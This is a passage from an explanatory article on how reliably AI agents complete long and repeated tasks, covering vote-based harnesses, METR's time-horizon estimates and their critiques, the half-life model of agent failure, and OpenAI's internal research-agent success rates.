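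The system then chose each move by voting, asking for answers until one had k more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). When each vote is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong move in a million, so a run of this length would succeed only about a third of the time. Raising the lead to four leaves about one wrong move in 96 million, and the run would succeed 99% of the time, with an average of just over four votes per move. With a simple best-of-three vote, the system would almost certainly make at least one wrong move.

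The system also discarded suspicious answers, such as those in the wrong format, before counting the votes. Meyerson and colleagues thought that a model that gets the format wrong may also have made a mistake in its reasoning. Discarding these answers matters because voting can't correct errors that many tries share.

A short program can solve the puzzle too, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to know whether models could carry out a very long procedure, and found that relatively small models without special reasoning training were enough. Their result shows that a constant error rate doesn't by itself rule out long jobs, but the method has demanding requirements:

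- Someone has to divide the job into steps beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find a good division by itself.
- On every step, the right answer must be likelier than any wrong one.
- The information for a step has to fit in a short prompt.
- The harness has to recognize when two answers are the same. In this experiment, they had to match exactly.

Repairing a web server meets few of these conditions. The steps aren't known in advance, and the right next command depends on what the previous one revealed. The harness could hold a vote on a proposed deletion before carrying it out, which would catch a mistyped folder name. But if the voters aren't told in the prompt that an auditor needs the old logs, they will probably all approve the deletion.

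### How METR estimates a time horizon

Few real jobs divide into equal steps, so METR measures length by how long a job takes a person. An agent's time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimated it with a set of 228 tasks, most of them related to software:

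1. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, using a geometric mean so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. For 29% of the tasks, there were too few valid times, and METR used an expert's value.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program scores every attempt.
3. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis.
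4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

GPT-4's 50% horizon, for example, is about four minutes. METR bases the horizon on how long tasks take a person and ignores how long the agent takes, so it doesn't show how long an agent can work. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours may also be unreliable on shorter tasks. If its 80% horizon is a quarter as long, it fails a fifth of tasks that take a person two and a half hours.

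In the 2025 paper, METR's researchers found that the 50% and 80% horizons had both doubled about every seven months. They wrote that they had too few tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%. An owner would want success rates that high for unattended work on a live server.

### Whether agents have a half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a way to estimate the missing figures. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. This is the pⁿ calculation with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

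Under this model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, a 90% horizon of 1.5 hours, and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes.

The data only roughly fit a constant failure rate, which predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be about three times shorter than its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a factor of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR found that the factor was generally four to six across models. Agents fail more of the short tasks and fewer of the long ones than a constant rate predicts.

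People fit the constant-failure-rate model even less well. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mix people of different ability.

Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. Zhao quotes him as concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent becomes safer to leave alone the further it gets into a task. Zhao proves that a horizon curve can't establish such a decline, because the same pattern appears if each task has a constant failure rate and some tasks are harder than others. The table illustrates this with an agent that has a 10% chance of failing each hour on half of the tasks and a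 50% chance on the rest.

| Task length | Success on easier half | Success on harder half | Average success | Prediction from the one-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 24% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 6% |

The average success rate falls more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts, even though the failure rate never declines within any task. At eight hours, nearly all the successes come from the easier half of the tasks.

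Repeated runs also test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, completing a one-hour task four times in a row is as hard as completing a four-hour task of the same kind once, so the 50% horizon for succeeding in all four runs should be four times shorter than the horizon for a single run. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which found it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

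So a constant failure rate within each task doesn't fit either, at least if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Failures may become more frequent as a task goes on, or longer tasks may be harder from the start, as in the arithmetic experiment. To tell these apart, researchers would have to record whether each run was still on course at some fixed point. Until they do, the half-life is a reasonable rule of thumb near the task lengths METR has tested, but a poor basis for predicting 99% success.

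### Horizons of a work week

Estimates of the longest horizons are the least certain. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had human times that came from actual attempts. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do most of the tasks, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit.

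On November 20, METR published a new version of its chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as in the 2025 paper. Faisal doesn't give a success rate or a margin of error, but the work week is presumably the task length at which models succeed half the time. Most of the human completion times behind that figure are estimates.

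At that pace, the 80% horizon would reach a work week seven to nine months after the 50% horizon does, if it is still four to six times shorter.

The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. There were only a few judgment tasks, so it is difficult to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

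Nguyen and Fithian recently reanalyzed METR's earlier results without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

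ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider.
- Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had averaged only the successful attempts, which makes tasks look quicker than they are.
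- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time is more stable because an error that affects all the human times equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, which doesn't change the growth rate. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. Even an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizons equals only about four months of progress at the current pace. Such an error matters more to someone deciding whether to give an agent a two-day job now than to someone forecasting the next few years.

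### Success on real research work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and most are scored automatically, so the results may overstate how well agents do on work that people need done. OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use agents. One of them, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the report, agents were taking on harder tasks and succeeding more often, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

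Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the main figures from OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Agents can complete some tasks lasting days and still fail more than half of those lasting a few hours, so the kind of work evidently matters at least as much as its length.

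The author and investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that these data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. He compared the 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons predicted from the same models' benchmark results. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam's figures imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, although Faisal gives an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

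Naam's post responds to three objections. One is that the predictions rely on converting scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks into time horizons. The conversion probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because the predicted 80% horizons are six to seven hours, roughly what a 50% horizon of a work week would imply.

Another objection is that Anthropic's agents may be far ahead of those at OpenAI and Google. This is hard to test because, as Naam complains, Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

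The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR's tasks are all meant to be possible, but employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the information and access provided. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. An agent whose 80% horizon on possible tasks is a quarter of its 50% horizon on those tasks would then have an 80% horizon on all requests of only a sixteenth of that 50% horizon. If 20% of requests are impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon unless it completed every possible one.

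OpenAI's figures suggest that something like this is happening. An agent that succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and fails at a constant rate should complete only about 4% of three-hour tasks, but the observed rate is 46%. The success rate in real work falls slowly as tasks get longer, but it is already low for short ones. Many failures must therefore have causes unrelated to length, such as unclear requests, missing permissions or kinds of work that the agent does badly. It is misleading to say that such an agent has a horizon of a few minutes, because it completes almost half of three-hour tasks.

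Naam is still right that the benchmark figures don't describe this work. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's data suggest a horizon of around two hours, about a twentieth of METR's work week. Faisal reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Another weakness of the comparison is that a researcher may step in to save time or change the goal, so a task that received human help isn't always one the agent would have failed.

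### Repeated attempts at the same task

Long tasks and repeated tasks both give an agent more chances to fail. But when an agent repeats a task, its results depend heavily on which task it is. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases in METR's data, an agent either succeeded in all of its runs at a task or failed in all of them. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

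Newer agents, such as GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench, show the same pattern. An owner who has seen an agent complete a job several times therefore has more reason to trust it with that job than its average pass rate suggests, as long as the job stays the same.

Rabanser and colleagues ran agents five times on each task in GAIA and τ-bench, and found that agents that could solve a task often failed on some of the runs. Across models released over 24 months, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even though the models became much more accurate.

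Part of this result comes from their measure of consistency, which gives the highest score even to a model that fails a task every time. A model that goes from always failing hard tasks to sometimes solving them therefore scores as less consistent, even though it is more useful. This may also help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason, that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

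Even when the outcome was the same, the agents worked differently from run to run. They mostly chose the same types of action but in a different order, which can matter on a live server, for example when two scripts change the same settings file. The amount of computing they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA, and this makes the cost of a job hard to predict.

In ordinary use, tasks rarely repeat exactly, so Rabanser and colleagues also changed the conditions. They made tools fail 20% of the time, and in a separate test they renamed fields and altered data formats. Most models performed well in both tests. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt many models' performance more, although the latest models had improved somewhat. Someone who has found instructions that work for a recurring job can save them and reuse them word for word.
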